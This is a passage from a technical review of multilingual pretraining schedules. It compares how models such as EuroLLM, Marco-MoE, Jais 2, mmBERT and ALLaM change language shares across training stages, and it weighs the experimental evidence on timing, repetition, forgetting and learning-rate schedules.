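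The later gains are better evidence that changing the languages helped, since the learning rate was already very low and English scores barely moved. But the kind of text had changed too. By the last stage, almost a tenth of the tokens were synthetic multiple-choice questions on regional topics, and another 14% were translated question-and-answer pairs. Most of the benchmarks also consist of questions, many of them multiple-choice, so the model may have improved partly because it had trained on a similar format.

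The nine languages added late may not have been new to the model, because Qwen3 is multilingual. The team later trained a 64-language version from the checkpoint at the end of the second stage. This version's English average was 63.6, almost the same as the 29-language model's 63.7. Reusing the checkpoint avoided repeating the first 4.1 trillion tokens of training, which is a practical reason to add languages late.

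### DatologyAI: a small share that doubles twice

DatologyAI, a company that prepares training data, used a gentler version of the same idea in *Insights from Multilingual Curation for a 20-Trillion-Token Dataset* (2026). It trained models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens each. Text in thirteen non-English languages made up 5% of the first 650 billion tokens, 10% of the next 250 billion and 20% of the last 100 billion. That is 7.75% of the whole run, or about 6 billion tokens per language.

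The company took the schedule from Trinity Large, a 400-billion-parameter model trained on 17 trillion tokens of its data. The company says the rising share is a way to balance several streams of data, including code, science and reasoning.

On multilingual tests, the two models matched or beat other open models trained with four to ten times as much computing power. DatologyAI credits the quality of its data, and its separate experiments on quality support that explanation. It didn't train a comparison model with 7.75% multilingual text from start to finish, so the schedule's contribution is unknown.

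### Models built around one language or region

Some developers of Arabic or Hindi models add extra Arabic or Hindi text in the last stage of pretraining, but others have used that stage for mathematics and code.

*Jais 2* (2026) describes Arabic-English models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The first stage was 28% Arabic, 40% general web text, 20% mathematics, 10% code and 2% synthetic text. The developers had found a slightly lower Arabic share efficient in small trials, but they raised it to use all 624 billion of their Arabic tokens. In the annealing stage, the last 10% of training, Arabic fell to 20% and general web text to 24%, while mathematics doubled to 40%.

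They chose this mixture by testing five options on 2.7-billion-parameter models, varying the mixture only in the last 10% of training. These tests are unusually useful because one of the five options continued the first-stage mixture.

| Last 10% of training | Arabic share | Mathematics share | Arabic score | English score | Mathematics score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-stage mixture continued | 28% | 20% | 42.52 | 47.50 | 3.36 |
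| More Arabic | 40% | 15% | 42.74 | 47.63 | 2.12 |
| Mostly Arabic | 80% | 5% | 43.00 | 46.99 | 2.43 |
| Mostly mathematics | 5% | 80% | 41.35 | 46.64 | 3.34 |
| Chosen mixture | 20% | 40% | 42.66 | 47.71 | 2.35 |

Raising Arabic from 28% to 80% improved the Arabic score by only half a point and lowered the English score by half a point. Cutting Arabic to 5% lowered the Arabic score by more than a point. The chosen mixture gave the best English score and a slightly better Arabic score than the unchanged mixture, even though it contained less Arabic. The mathematics scores are too close to zero to be informative, and doubling the mathematics share didn't raise them.

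*Jais 2* also mentions average improvements of 5–9% from changing the mixture during annealing, but the differences in these tests were much smaller. Differences of a few tenths of a point could be noise, since the developers report no repeated runs. After annealing with less Arabic, they trained the model for two more epochs on a new corpus that included their best Arabic material, mixed half and half with the original data.

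The fall is steeper in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), which describes continued pretraining on a new mixture. Indian languages made up 44.8% of the 974 billion tokens in its broad stage and 11.7% of the 196 billion tokens in its annealing stage. Other non-English languages rose only from 0.54% to 2.9%, so English text, code and other specialised data replaced most of the lost share.

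Two models instead raised their non-English share late in training. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) describes a Portuguese-English model whose Portuguese share fell from 61% to 54%, then rose to 75% in the decay stage, when the developers wanted to emphasise high-quality native text. They adjusted the proportions based on benchmark scores at early checkpoints. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) reports that the developers raised the share of German again in the annealing stage, which brought the multilingual share to 15.32%. They added German text that included translations of an English dataset and synthetic reasoning text, and dropped the lower tiers of web text.

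### Keeping the languages steady

Fatimah, Corrêa and colleagues (2026, *Raising Bars, Not Parameters*) kept the languages nearly balanced when they trained LilMoo, a Hindi-English model with about 0.6 billion parameters. Hindi made up 48.5%, 52% and 53% of the tokens in the three stages. But the team changed the quality of the text across stages by giving increasing weight to the documents with the highest educational scores.

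LilMoo averaged 9.94 on a combined score for six Hindi benchmarks, against 8.70 for a Hindi-only model that Fatimah and colleagues trained with about the same computing power. The Hindi-only model was trained in a single stage, with a cosine schedule and less selective filtering, so it's unclear from this comparison which change helped. The researchers leave tests of the curriculum to future work. The Hindi-only model did better on Global PIQA, a test that draws on local customs and everyday life, and they suggest that the English text may have weakened this kind of knowledge.

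*Apertus* (2025) describes two Swiss models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, trained on text in 1,811 languages. About 40% of the text was not in English. The 15-trillion-token run had five data phases. The last began at 13.5 trillion tokens, when the developers lowered the learning rate and switched to their highest-quality sources.

That last phase, an annealing stage with better data, had less effect than expected on the larger model. Its loss didn't start falling noticeably faster, and its benchmark scores made no large jump, unlike the 8-billion-parameter model's. The developers suspect that they set the peak learning rate too low and that the model was still adapting to the fourth phase's mixture when the fifth began.

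The loss curves of Apertus and LilMoo also jump whenever the mixture changes, because some kinds of text are easier to predict than others. A sudden drop in loss at the start of a stage therefore doesn't mean that the model has improved.

### What the largest developers disclose

Most of this evidence comes from small and mid-sized projects that publish their recipes. *EuroLLM-22B* describes the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as closed, and notes that even the developers of Llama, Qwen and Gemma, whose models anyone can download, reveal little about their training data and procedures. Meta's Llama 3 report, for example, mentions an increase in non-English data during training but doesn't give the share before and after.

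When developers publish figures, they usually give one total for all non-English languages. *Insights from Multilingual Curation for a 20-Trillion-Token Dataset* cites multilingual shares of 12% for Hugging Face's SmolLM3 and 20% for Liquid AI's LFM. To compare models by individual language, DatologyAI had to estimate how many tokens each model was trained on, and it could make reasonable estimates for only some models. Nvidia is more open about categories of data. The developers of the German-English model compared their annealing mixture with that of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano, and give 5% as the multilingual share of their reference mixture.

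These totals don't show how any single language's share changed. Even if a model's multilingual share stayed constant, its mixture could have shifted from Spanish to Swahili near the end of pretraining, as Marco-MoE's shifted towards Chinese in its second stage.

### The schedules compared

The table lists the schedules in the order of their stages.

| Model | Tokens per stage | Languages counted | Share per stage |
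|---|---|---|---|
| EuroLLM-9B | 3.6 trillion, 400 billion, 40 billion | All except English | 45%, 60.5%, 44.5% |
| TildeOpen | 150 billion, 1.35 trillion, 500 billion | 34 European languages | Near-equal, near-natural, near-equal |
| Marco-MoE | 2.4 trillion, 1.7 trillion, 500 billion, 500 billion | All except English | About 30%, 30%, 62.5%, 87.5% |
| DatologyAI's models | 650 billion, 250 billion, 100 billion | 13 non-English languages | 5%, 10%, 20% |
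| Jais 2 | First 90% of training, last 10% | Arabic | 28%, 20% |
| Indic-first model | 974 billion, 196 billion | Indian languages | 44.8%, 11.7% |
| Tucano 2 | 292 billion, 140 billion, 74 billion | Portuguese | 61%, 54%, 75% |
| LilMoo | About 144 billion, 156 billion, 83 billion | Hindi | 48.5%, 52%, 53% |
| Apertus | 15 trillion over five phases | All except English | About 40% overall |

Such percentages are not always comparable. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* notes that developers may state a share as a fraction of either the whole mixture or the budget for one group of languages. In its records, the same allocation of code appears as 29.1% by one method and 53.2% by the other. Planned shares can also differ from what the model is trained on, for instance when a source runs out.

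The models that raise the share of smaller languages late in pretraining do so by very different amounts, and some also add a good deal of text in those languages overall. Compared with keeping the first-stage share for the whole run, EuroLLM-9B's schedule gave the non-English languages about 3% more tokens, Marco-MoE's about 29% more, and DatologyAI's 55% more. EuroLLM-9B's schedule therefore mainly changes timing and quality. With DatologyAI's schedule, a model could improve in the smaller languages simply because it was trained on more text in them, so a fair comparison would use a static mixture with the same total number of tokens in those languages.

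At the end of training, languages compete for tokens mainly with mathematics and code, which displaced Arabic in Jais 2 and the smaller European languages in EuroLLM-9B's last 40 billion tokens. Developers value this annealing stage for improving both reasoning and languages, but it has few tokens to divide between them. Translating reasoning data is one way around the conflict, since the same tokens then serve both purposes. Translated mathematics problems made up an eighth of Marco-MoE's last stage.

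Raising a language's share late in pretraining also tends to change the kind of text used for that language. Early in a run, most of the text in a smaller language comes from ordinary web pages written by its speakers. Near the end, more of it may be translated from English or written by another model, as in Marco-MoE and the German-English model. Translated text can supply facts and reasoning that are scarce in the language's own web pages, but it carries over English topics and sometimes English phrasing. Tucano 2's last stage instead emphasised native Portuguese. A higher share in the last stage may therefore improve exam scores in one model and natural writing in another, and a single multilingual average would not show which had improved.

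## Why might a scarce language gain more from being trained late?

The same text could be more useful near the end of training than at the beginning for several reasons. By then the model has learned from the larger languages, so it may need less text to learn a related one. A short final stage can give a small language a large share of the data without repeating its text many times. The model also has less time to forget what it has learned, and the learning rate is falling, which changes how much each batch alters the parameters. Researchers have tested some of these explanations much more thoroughly than others, and much of the evidence comes from translation models or from work on mathematics and code.

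### The arithmetic of repetition

In the earlier example of three languages with 900, 90 and 10 billion tokens of text, an exponent of 0.3 gives the smallest language 14.7% of the mixture. Over a run of one trillion tokens, that share amounts to 14.7 epochs of its text. In a final stage of 100 billion tokens, the same share is 14.7 billion tokens, or about 1.5 epochs. The table gives the total number of epochs for each language under three schedules.

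| Schedule | 900 billion tokens | 90 billion tokens | 10 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponent of 0.3 throughout | 0.6 | 3.2 | 14.7 |
| Natural distribution for 900 billion tokens, then 0.3 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| Smallest language left out for 900 billion tokens, then 0.3 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.5 |

Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining*, describe repetition as a trade-off. Each further pass teaches the model more of what the text contains, but also makes it fit accidental details of those documents. At some point, which varies with the data and the model, the harm outweighs the benefit. Marone and colleagues wanted to keep mmBERT's smaller languages below about five epochs, which was one reason they added most of those languages late.

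But a static mixture that gave the smallest language 2.4% of the tokens would repeat its text just as often as the schedule in the second row, so repetition alone is not a reason to train a language late. The late schedule is better only if the model learns more from text concentrated in one block, or placed near the end, than from the same text spread over the whole run.

### Precedents in machine translation

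Translation researchers ran into this problem early, because most language pairs have few translated sentences and a model passes over them many times. Wang, Zhai and Hassan Awadalla (2020), in *Multi-task Learning for Multilingual Neural Machine Translation*, used a hand-made schedule that started at the natural distribution and flattened as training went on. In epoch k the sampling temperature was

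temperature = min(5, 1 + 0.8 × (k − 1))

As exponents, the values for the first six epochs are 1, 0.56, 0.38, 0.29, 0.24 and 0.2, and they stay at 0.2 after that. Most of the flattening therefore happens by the third epoch.

Wang and colleagues wanted to protect high-resource languages, which usually lose translation quality in a multilingual model. One suggested cause was that the model converges before learning them well. They compared the schedule with a fixed temperature of 5 on ten languages translated to and from English. The schedule improved translation for high-resource languages such as French and German and made little difference to Latvian. To their surprise, it also clearly improved low-resource languages, even though it would have shown the model fewer examples of them over the same number of steps.

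Meta's *No Language Left Behind* (2022), a project to translate among about 200 languages, introduced language pairs in phases. Its developers first trained a model on all the pairs and noted when each began to overfit. They then trained again for 100,000 steps, starting with the pairs least prone to overfitting. They added a second group with 40,000 steps left, and the pairs most prone to overfitting with 20,000 left.

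Elbayad, Sun and Bhosale (2022), in *Fixing MoE Over-Fitting on Low-Resource Languages in Multilingual Machine Translation*, tested this on 53 languages with a mixture-of-experts model. They compared it with phases based only on the number of training examples, and with a stronger form of dropout. Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training to make it harder for the network to memorise its data. The scores below measure how much translations out of English overlap with a reference translation. The last column covers languages with fewer than 100,000 sentence pairs.

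| Training method | All languages | Very low-resource languages |
|---|---|---|
| Everything from the start | 44.3 | 32.5 |
| Phases by number of examples | 43.7 | 32.5 |
| Phases by onset of overfitting | 44.7 | 33.3 |
| Stronger dropout, everything from the start | 44.7 | 33.4 |
| Stronger dropout and phases by onset of overfitting | 44.3 | 33.1 |

Introducing fragile language pairs late helped about as much as stronger dropout did, and combining the two gave no further gain. In this test, the late start seems to have helped mainly by preventing overfitting. Combining the two did help in the full *No Language Left Behind* model, which was larger and used more data, with the largest gains for low-resource pairs.

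### Choi and colleagues' experiment

In the 2023 study that supplied the mC4 figures at the start, Choi and colleagues asked whether a two-stage schedule could beat a range of static mixtures. They trained first on a high-resource language, then on a mixture of that language and the scarce ones.

Choi and colleagues began with small translation models. The high-resource pair was English to French, with 40.9 million examples. The scarce pairs were English to Romanian, with 610,320, and English to Hindi, with 313,748. In the Romanian experiment, the model trained on French alone for 400,000 steps and then on French and Romanian together for 50,000. In the Hindi experiment, the French stage lasted 300,000 steps. The researchers tried nine shares for the scarce pair, from 10% to 90%, both in the second stage and in static runs of the same total length.

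Plotting the French loss against the Romanian loss for each static run gives a frontier of the best compromises. The two-stage runs went beyond this frontier, reaching a lower Romanian loss than any static mixture without sacrificing French completely. The result was the same for Hindi, which has much less in common with French, and for models with twice as many layers.

Four further comparisons helped to narrow down the cause:

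- **Restarting the learning rate.** The two-stage method restarts the learning-rate schedule and clears the optimizer's running averages between stages. Choi and colleagues did the same to static runs, keeping the mixture unchanged, and the static runs still did worse.
- **More dropout.** The two-stage models fitted the Romanian training examples less closely, which suggested that the method was limiting overfitting. But raising dropout in the static runs didn't produce the same improvement.
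- **Romanian alone in the second stage.** The model overfitted Romanian and forgot French. Its Romanian was also worse than when the second stage included French.
- **Two high-resource languages.** Training on French before adding Chinese, which had 26 million examples, brought no gain over static mixtures. Performance in each language depended on how much of its own data the model had seen.

The Romanian data was repeated far more than is usual in language-model pretraining. Each step used 1,024 examples. The best static share for Romanian was 40%, so a 450,000-step run would have gone through the Romanian examples about 300 times. The best two-stage run used 50% Romanian for 50,000 steps, or about 42 passes. Part of the benefit of training Romanian late may therefore come from avoiding a degree of overfitting that would not occur in runs with much less repetition, such as TildeOpen's, which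 repeated text up to about 2.5 times.

Less repetition can't be the whole explanation, however. Spreading those 42 passes over the full run would have given Romanian a static share of about 6%, lower than any that Choi and colleagues tried. Static runs did best on Romanian at 40%, so performance would probably have been worse at 6%. The same examples seem to have helped more in a concentrated block after the French training.

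The language-modelling experiment was much larger. Choi and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter version of mT5, Google's multilingual model, first on English alone and then on a mixture of English, Hindi, Gujarati, Swahili and Scottish Gaelic, sampled with an exponent of 0.3. By the sampling formula, English would get about 70% of that mixture and Gaelic a little under 4%. They compared this run mainly with a static run that used the same exponent, and they restarted the learning rate halfway through a second static run.

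Restarting helped the static run somewhat, but the two-stage model reached a lower loss in Gujarati, Gaelic and Swahili. Choi and colleagues show these gains as curves and don't state their size. English improved slightly too. Hindi was the exception, probably because it had enough text to benefit from more time in the mixture.

This is weaker evidence about timing than the translation experiment, because a static mixture with less Gaelic might have closed some of the gap. The static run overfitted the smallest languages before it had finished learning English. Choi and colleagues couldn't try every set of shares at this size. They had used smaller models to choose the exponent from four common values, and had found UniMax no better. Later experiments, with different models and controls, have found little or no benefit from changing the order.

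### A better start, and more learning from each example

Choi and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to two things, the first of which is transfer. When the second stage began, the model trained on French was already better at Romanian than a model with random parameters, and the English-trained model was likewise better at all four new languages. A static run also benefits from transfer eventually, but it uses up many passes over the scarce text while the model is still learning things it could have learned from French or English.

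This would explain why Hindi gained about as much as Romanian. In both cases the model translated from English, so what it had learned about reading English carried over regardless of the output language. It would also explain why Chinese gained nothing, since the model depends less on transfer when a language has plenty of its own data. Marone and colleagues expected a more specific kind of transfer in mmBERT. They included Icelandic in the first stage so that the model would quickly learn Faroese, a close relative, in the last stage.

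Experiments that varied the length of the first stage also supported this explanation. With a much smaller version of mT5 and a fixed total of 500,000 steps, more time on English lowered the model's best loss in Gujarati, Gaelic and Swahili, even though it left less time for those languages. The model got worse at English and Hindi. English got worse because the learning rate rose again at the restart, which temporarily undid some of what the model had learned, and a short second stage left little time to recover.

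The other cause is that a model seems to learn more from each example of a language when that language has a larger share of the training mixture. In the static translation runs, the loss on Romanian training examples fell more slowly at low shares than at high ones. On new Romanian text, raising the share helped only until the model began to overfit. A short second stage can use a high share and stop before the model overfits.

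*Upsample or Upweight?* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2024) offers a partial explanation. Developers can emphasise a scarce language by showing the model more examples of it, or by showing few examples and multiplying their effect on the parameters. The paper proves that both methods move the parameters in the same direction on average, but that individual updates vary more with multiplying. In training on Czech and Romanian, the variance in the size of the updates was 2.25 with multiplying and 0.62 with more examples. The loss also fell faster with more examples, especially when the mixture was more even across languages.

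Li, Xu and colleagues' result supports giving the scarce language a high share for a limited time, but it doesn't settle when. They recommend doing so at the beginning, and in their tests that order did better than Choi and colleagues' schedule.

The mixture in the second stage still needs to include the larger languages. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* reports the same pattern Choi and colleagues saw with Romanian. The researchers continued training Llama 3.1 8B on 200 million tokens of Basque. Mixing in general pretraining text raised accuracy on a Basque test of everyday reasoning by up to 2%, even though it diluted the Basque. They suggest that the general text steadies the first few updates after the switch and reduces overfitting to a small sample.

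### Less time to forget

A model that learns a language early may forget some of it during later training. *Analyzing the Mono- and Cross-Lingual Pretraining Dynamics of Multilingual Language Models* (2022) followed a copy of XLM-R through its training. For many languages, the final version was worse than an earlier one, which the researchers take as a sign of forgetting. The evidence isn't conclusive, because overfitting could cause a similar decline in languages whose text the run repeated many times.

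*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) tests forgetting more directly by pretraining a model on English and French, continuing with English only, and then measuring how quickly it relearns French. Early in the English-only phase, the model relearned French almost immediately. About ten times further into that phase, relearning took nearly as long as it took a model that had never seen French to learn it. Removing a language is a harsher test than lowering its share, so forgetting should be milder in a run that keeps some French throughout.

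Some forgetting happens even when the mixture never changes. In *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025) tested finished models on their own training batches. The models did little better on the earliest batches than on text they had never seen. They did best on batches from late in training, though often not the very last ones.

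Part of the explanation lies in how AdamW, the usual training algorithm, updates a model. At every step it adds a change based on the current batch and also shrinks all the parameters slightly, which is known as weight decay. The weight that the change from step i still has in the finished model is

weight of step i = η_i × λ × (1 − η_(i+1) × λ) × (1 − η_(i+2) × λ) × … × (1 − η_T × λ)

Here η_i is the learning rate at step i, λ is the strength of weight decay and T is the last step. Each later step shrinks the change made at step i by one of the factors in parentheses. If η × λ stays at 0.0001, for example, about 37% of a change remains after 10,000 more steps. With a constant learning rate, the latest text therefore has the most influence. But if the rate falls to zero, η_i is almost zero for the last batches, so they have little influence, and the most influential batches come somewhat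 earlier. Bergsma and colleagues found that the formula overstates the influence of early batches and corrected it for how far training had progressed.

They then checked whether the position of the peak matters in practice. They trained ten models, each with 610 million parameters, on 50 billion tokens. Every model received the same 5 billion tokens of code-rich text, but in a different tenth of the run. The loss on new code-rich text was lowest when that text came at the point where models remember their training batches best. This placement also beat spreading the text evenly. Only the timing of the code-rich text varied, but the experiment did not test a scarce language.

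Saving all the scarce data for the end can still be a mistake. In a separate set of small-scale experiments, *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* measures gains by how many times as much scarce data a simpler schedule would need to match them. For instruction-following text, mixing general text into the last stage gave a factor of 2.06, and also moving some of the scarce text to the first stage raised it to 4.80. That additional step raised the factor from 1.85 to 2.49 for mathematics but left it at 1.53 for code.

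### The falling learning rate

Choi and colleagues restarted the learning rate because, in preliminary experiments without a restart, the model learned newly introduced languages extremely slowly once the rate had decayed. They also tried gradually raising the share of the scarce language under a single cosine schedule, but by the time the share was high enough to matter, the learning rate was too low for the model to learn much from the extra data. A schedule with a slower decay solved that problem but gave worse results overall.

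The developers of EuroLLM-9B and mmBERT changed the mixture just as the learning rate began its final decay, and they didn't restart the rate. Their trapezoid schedules had kept it at its peak until then, so it didn't need restarting. In the small-scale experiments in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, one continuous trapezoid schedule worked much better than two separate cosine schedules with a restart between them. The separate schedules would have needed 2.8 to 9.9 times as much scarce data to match it.

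The shape of the learning-rate schedule also mattered in *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026), which compares four runs of a small model. Raising the proportion of carefully selected text in the last 10% of training gave the best score with a trapezoid schedule, but with a cosine schedule it gave a slightly lower score than leaving the mixture unchanged. The developers suspect that the cosine schedule left the learning rate too low for the model to adapt to the new mixture. Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining*, blame the same problem for the disappointing results of earlier attempts to save the best text for last.

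*Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) reports the most thorough test, with more than 250 training runs. In the main experiments, the researchers started with a 630-million-parameter model already trained on 200 billion tokens of web text and continued training it on another 21 billion tokens, of which between 10% and 48% were mathematics. In each comparison, they kept the amount of mathematics fixed and varied when in training it appeared.

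With a constant learning rate, the loss on mathematics was lowest when all the mathematics came at the end. When the rate fell throughout the 21 billion tokens of training, it was better to introduce the mathematics earlier and mix it with web text. Text at the end is the most recent the model has trained on, but under a falling rate it also changes the model least.

It worked best to add the new text while the learning rate was still at its peak and to start the decay well after that. In all 19 sets of runs that varied the start of the decay, it was best to lower the rate only during the last 10% to 40% of the period containing the new text. This also held for a mixture-of-experts model and with code in place of mathematics. For the 630-million-parameter model with a sudden switch to the new mixture, it was best to lower the rate over the last 40% of that period.

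If the same proportion held for languages, EuroLLM-9B's developers would have done better to keep the learning rate at its peak for the first 240 billion of the second stage's 400 billion tokens. mmBERT's middle stage was closer to the recommended pattern, since its developers added 50 languages during the plateau, 600 billion tokens before the decay began. But they added most of the model's languages only when the decay began.

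No one has run these comparisons with a scarce language as the new text, and languages may behave differently. A model has to learn new vocabulary and grammar for an unfamiliar language, which may take larger updates than learning from more mathematics written in English. Marco-MoE's multilingual scores did keep rising after the learning rate had almost reached its minimum, but its starting model was already multilingual. A very low rate may be enough to strengthen a familiar language but too low to teach a new one.

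## Can a language be left out until late in training?

mmBERT's training left out 1,723 of its 1,833 languages until the last 100 billion of about 3 trillion tokens. Its developers tested two of these late languages and found that the model had learned a useful amount of both. They didn't check whether it would have learned more from the same text earlier in training, and small experiments published in 2026 mostly favour an earlier start. Other developers add a language even later, to a finished model, and their results show what can go wrong when a new language is added abruptly.

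### The last stage of mmBERT

mmBERT is an encoder, a model that developers use to classify or search for texts rather than to write them. In pretraining, it learns to fill in tokens that the training program has hidden. The table shows its three stages, with the all-languages version of the last one.

| Stage | Tokens | Languages | Sampling exponent | English share | Hidden tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
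| First | 2.3 trillion | 60 | 0.7 | 34.5% | 30% |
| Second | 600 billion | 110 | 0.5 | 12.1% | 15% |
| Last | 100 billion | 1,833 | 0.3 | 10.2% | 5% |

Marone and colleagues applied the exponents only to their multilingual web corpus, which supplied 60% of the text in the first stage and most of it in the later ones. The 50 languages they added in the second stage each had more than 200 million tokens available. They also switched to more strictly filtered text and longer passages in that stage, so the languages were not the only thing that changed.

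They trained three versions of the last stage. The first was meant to focus on English, though only 17.9% of its text was English. The second kept the 110 languages of the middle stage, with 13.2% English, and the third included all 1,833 languages. For the larger model, which has 307 million parameters, they combined the best checkpoint of each version using TIES-merging. This method keeps each version's largest parameter changes, chooses a direction where those changes conflict, and averages what remains. Merging the three versions didn't work for the smaller model, so they averaged several checkpoints of the all-languages version instead.

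Marone and colleagues tested whether the model had learned the late languages by comparing the all-languages version with the 110-language version on question answering in Tigrinya and Faroese, two of the few late languages with good tests. They fine-tuned the models on English questions and scored the answers by F1, which measures overlap with the correct answer on a scale of 0 to 100. For the larger model, including the late languages raised the score by 12.1 points (68%) in Tigrinya and 15.4 points (26%) in Faroese.

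Those percentages imply that the version trained without the two languages scored about 18 in Tigrinya and 59 in Faroese. It could answer many Faroese questions, probably because it had learned Icelandic and other related languages. The merged model kept most of the gains. On the Faroese test, it beat two much larger 2025 models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by 6 points and OpenAI's o3 by 8.3.

Marone and colleagues' test shows that 100 billion tokens under a falling learning rate are enough for a model to learn something useful about a new language. They also conclude that holding back languages with little text until late in training makes the best use of that text. The test doesn't support this, because their comparison model never trained on Tigrinya or Faroese. To show that adding a language late works better than adding it early, they would have needed another model that saw the same Faroese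 text from the start.

It isn't clear how well that model would have done. A language with 0.1% of the last stage would get 100 million tokens. Spread over the whole run, those would make up one token in 30,000. That might be too sparse for the model to learn much from, or it might work just as well.

### Late starts compared with early ones

Hwang, Edman and Fraser (2026) made this kind of comparison on a small scale in *Language Exposure Matters*. They trained models with 110 million parameters for ten passes over 100 million tokens of English, Dutch and Chinese Wikipedia text. One dominant language made up 50% to 90% of the tokens. Half of the models trained on a mix of all three languages throughout, while the others trained on the dominant language alone and then on equal amounts of all three. Each pair of models, one from each schedule, trained on the same text the same number of times.

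The mixed order had the better average in all 15 pairs. The gap was usually larger when one language heavily dominated the data. With 80% English, for example, the staged model got no Dutch or Chinese until after 70% of training. It scored 40.8 in Dutch and 40.2 in Chinese, compared with 46.6 and 44.4 for the mixed model.

Hwang and colleagues trained each model only once, but 15 results in the same direction are unlikely to be due to chance. The learning rate is a more serious concern. They carried the optimizer and the learning-rate schedule over from the first stage without restarting them, so the rate may already have been low when the late languages were added. Choi and colleagues had found that a model learns new languages extremely slowly at a low learning rate.

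Issam, Semerci and colleagues (2026), in *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models*, removed this problem by keeping the learning rate constant after warm-up. They trained each model on one of 15 first languages and introduced English at the start, or after 16,000, 32,000 or 48,000 of 64,000 steps. They then tested the models on English grammar and counted the sentences that the bilingual model got wrong but a model trained only on English judged correctly.

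When English was added last, these errors were clearly more common if the first language's grammar was very different from English, as with Japanese and Korean. The rank correlation between errors and grammatical distance was 0.74, compared with a weaker 0.37 when English was included from the start. A late start therefore seems riskier for a language unlike those the model has already been trained on. But a later start also meant less training on English, and Issam and colleagues didn't separate the two effects.

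The same difficulty affects *Beetle* (Salhan, Arnett and colleagues, 2026), a suite of 285 small bilingual models. *Beetle* varied when English joined a first language and how much English the models saw. Among models trained on 100 million tokens of web text, those given an even mixture from the start had the best average on an English grammar test, at 61.6%, compared with 52.9% for models with no English and 50% for guessing. Every bilingual schedule beat training without English, even one that introduced English after 80% of training, which agrees with the mmBERT result.

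The best of the other four schedules scored 56.3%. It spread English across the whole run in irregular bursts that made up 20% of the tokens. Two schedules that started English halfway through did worse on average, though they contained more English (25% and 33.5% of tokens). This suggests that starting early has some value apart from the amount of text. But for five of the 15 first languages, the halfway schedule with the most English had the best score of all.

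Salhan and colleagues also found that loss in the first language jumped when English was added, then fell part of the way back. The jump was larger for Chinese and Hindi than for Dutch and German. Foroutan and colleagues saw a similar temporary rise whenever they added languages, but in their experiments the order of adding them made no difference to final performance.

None of these experiments closely resembles mmBERT's last stage. The models were small, the late languages had plenty of text, and most of the models had been trained on only one language beforehand. mmBERT added Tigrinya and Faroese after training on 110 other languages, which should have given it more to build on. The results are still evidence against assuming that a late start is generally better.

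### ALLaM: Arabic after 4 trillion tokens of English

The Saudi Data and AI Authority introduced Arabic, a much larger language, late in training. *ALLaM* (Bari, Alnumay and colleagues, 2024) describes a 7-billion-parameter model that trained on 4 trillion tokens of English and code, then on 1.2 trillion tokens that were 45% Arabic. Arabic made up about 10% of all training tokens, all of it in the last 23% of the run.

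The developers chose this order after experiments with 1-billion-parameter models, in which starting with both languages sometimes made English worse or slowed the learning of both. They suspect that the smaller language gets diluted in the larger one, even when its share is raised. They give no scores for these experiments and don't say how often the problems occurred. Jais 2's developers instead used 28% Arabic from the first step, but the two projects differ too much in data and size for their scores to show which approach works better.

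Bari and colleagues chose the 45% share by testing six ratios of Arabic to English in runs of up to 20 billion tokens. They had 270 billion tokens of natural Arabic and doubled that by machine-translating English web pages, books, encyclopaedia articles and scientific papers. In their tests, the translated text made training more stable and reduced the loss of English ability. One possible reason is that the translations cover the same material as the English text, so adding the new language introduces less new subject matter.

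They also continued training Llama 2, Meta's mostly English model, on the same Arabic-English mixture. The model they had trained from scratch did better than the Llama 2 model of the same size. But it had been trained on twice as much English, 4 trillion tokens against 2 trillion, and its tokenizer was designed for both languages. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of planning for Arabic from the beginning.

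For the Llama 2 models, the developers kept the learning rate at the low value where Meta's training had ended. When they tried raising it and letting it fall again, the models usually forgot much of their English. Keeping the rate low is the reverse of what Choi and colleagues did, and it may have worked because there was so much new text. A model can learn a good deal from small updates over more than a trillion tokens, but not when a language has only 100 million.

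### Adding a language to a finished model

Continued pretraining is the extreme case of a late start, since the new language arrives after the model's original training is over. Longpre and colleagues found it more efficient than training from scratch up to a budget of 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. Few low-resource languages have close to that much text, so continued pretraining is often the more efficient option for them.

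Even developers with much more text now take this route. *Jais 3* (2026) describes six models with 0.9 billion to 375 billion parameters. The developers continued training from K2 Horizon, a family of finished models, instead of starting from scratch. Natural Arabic made up only about 19% of the new mixture, and translated or synthetic Arabic another 38%. The developers also replayed a fixed share of K2 Horizon's training data to protect its reasoning and English. The Arabic average rose by 9 to 35 points, though this includes the effect of later fine-tuning. K2 Horizon had also already been trained on Arabic, which was the second-largest of the 17 languages in the multilingual part of its data.

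Results are less predictable with little text and no such replay. In *Rethinking Multilingual Continual Pretraining*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2025) continued training three models in 36 configurations. They divided 14 languages into three groups and gave each group about 100 million tokens. For each model and group, they tried ordinary text and sentences paired with their translations, each with and without programming code. They tested the models on the trained languages and 25 related ones.

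The table shows how well Llama 3.1 8B, the strongest of the three, could identify the topic of a news text.

| Trained languages | Before | After ordinary text | After translation pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-resource | 76.6% | 64.2% | 71.4% |
| Medium-resource | 65.9% | 52.5% | 64.1% |
| Low-resource | 56.9% | 52.0% | 62.9% |

Training on ordinary text made the model worse even in the languages of that text. Training on translation pairs helped the low-resource languages but made the model worse at translating. It learned the format of the pairs and often added text in further languages after finishing a translation. For high-resource languages, it scored 7.5 on a standard measure of translation quality, compared with 25.5 after training on ordinary text. Adding code usually improved topic identification, which rose from 52.5% to 62.8% for the medium-resource languages.

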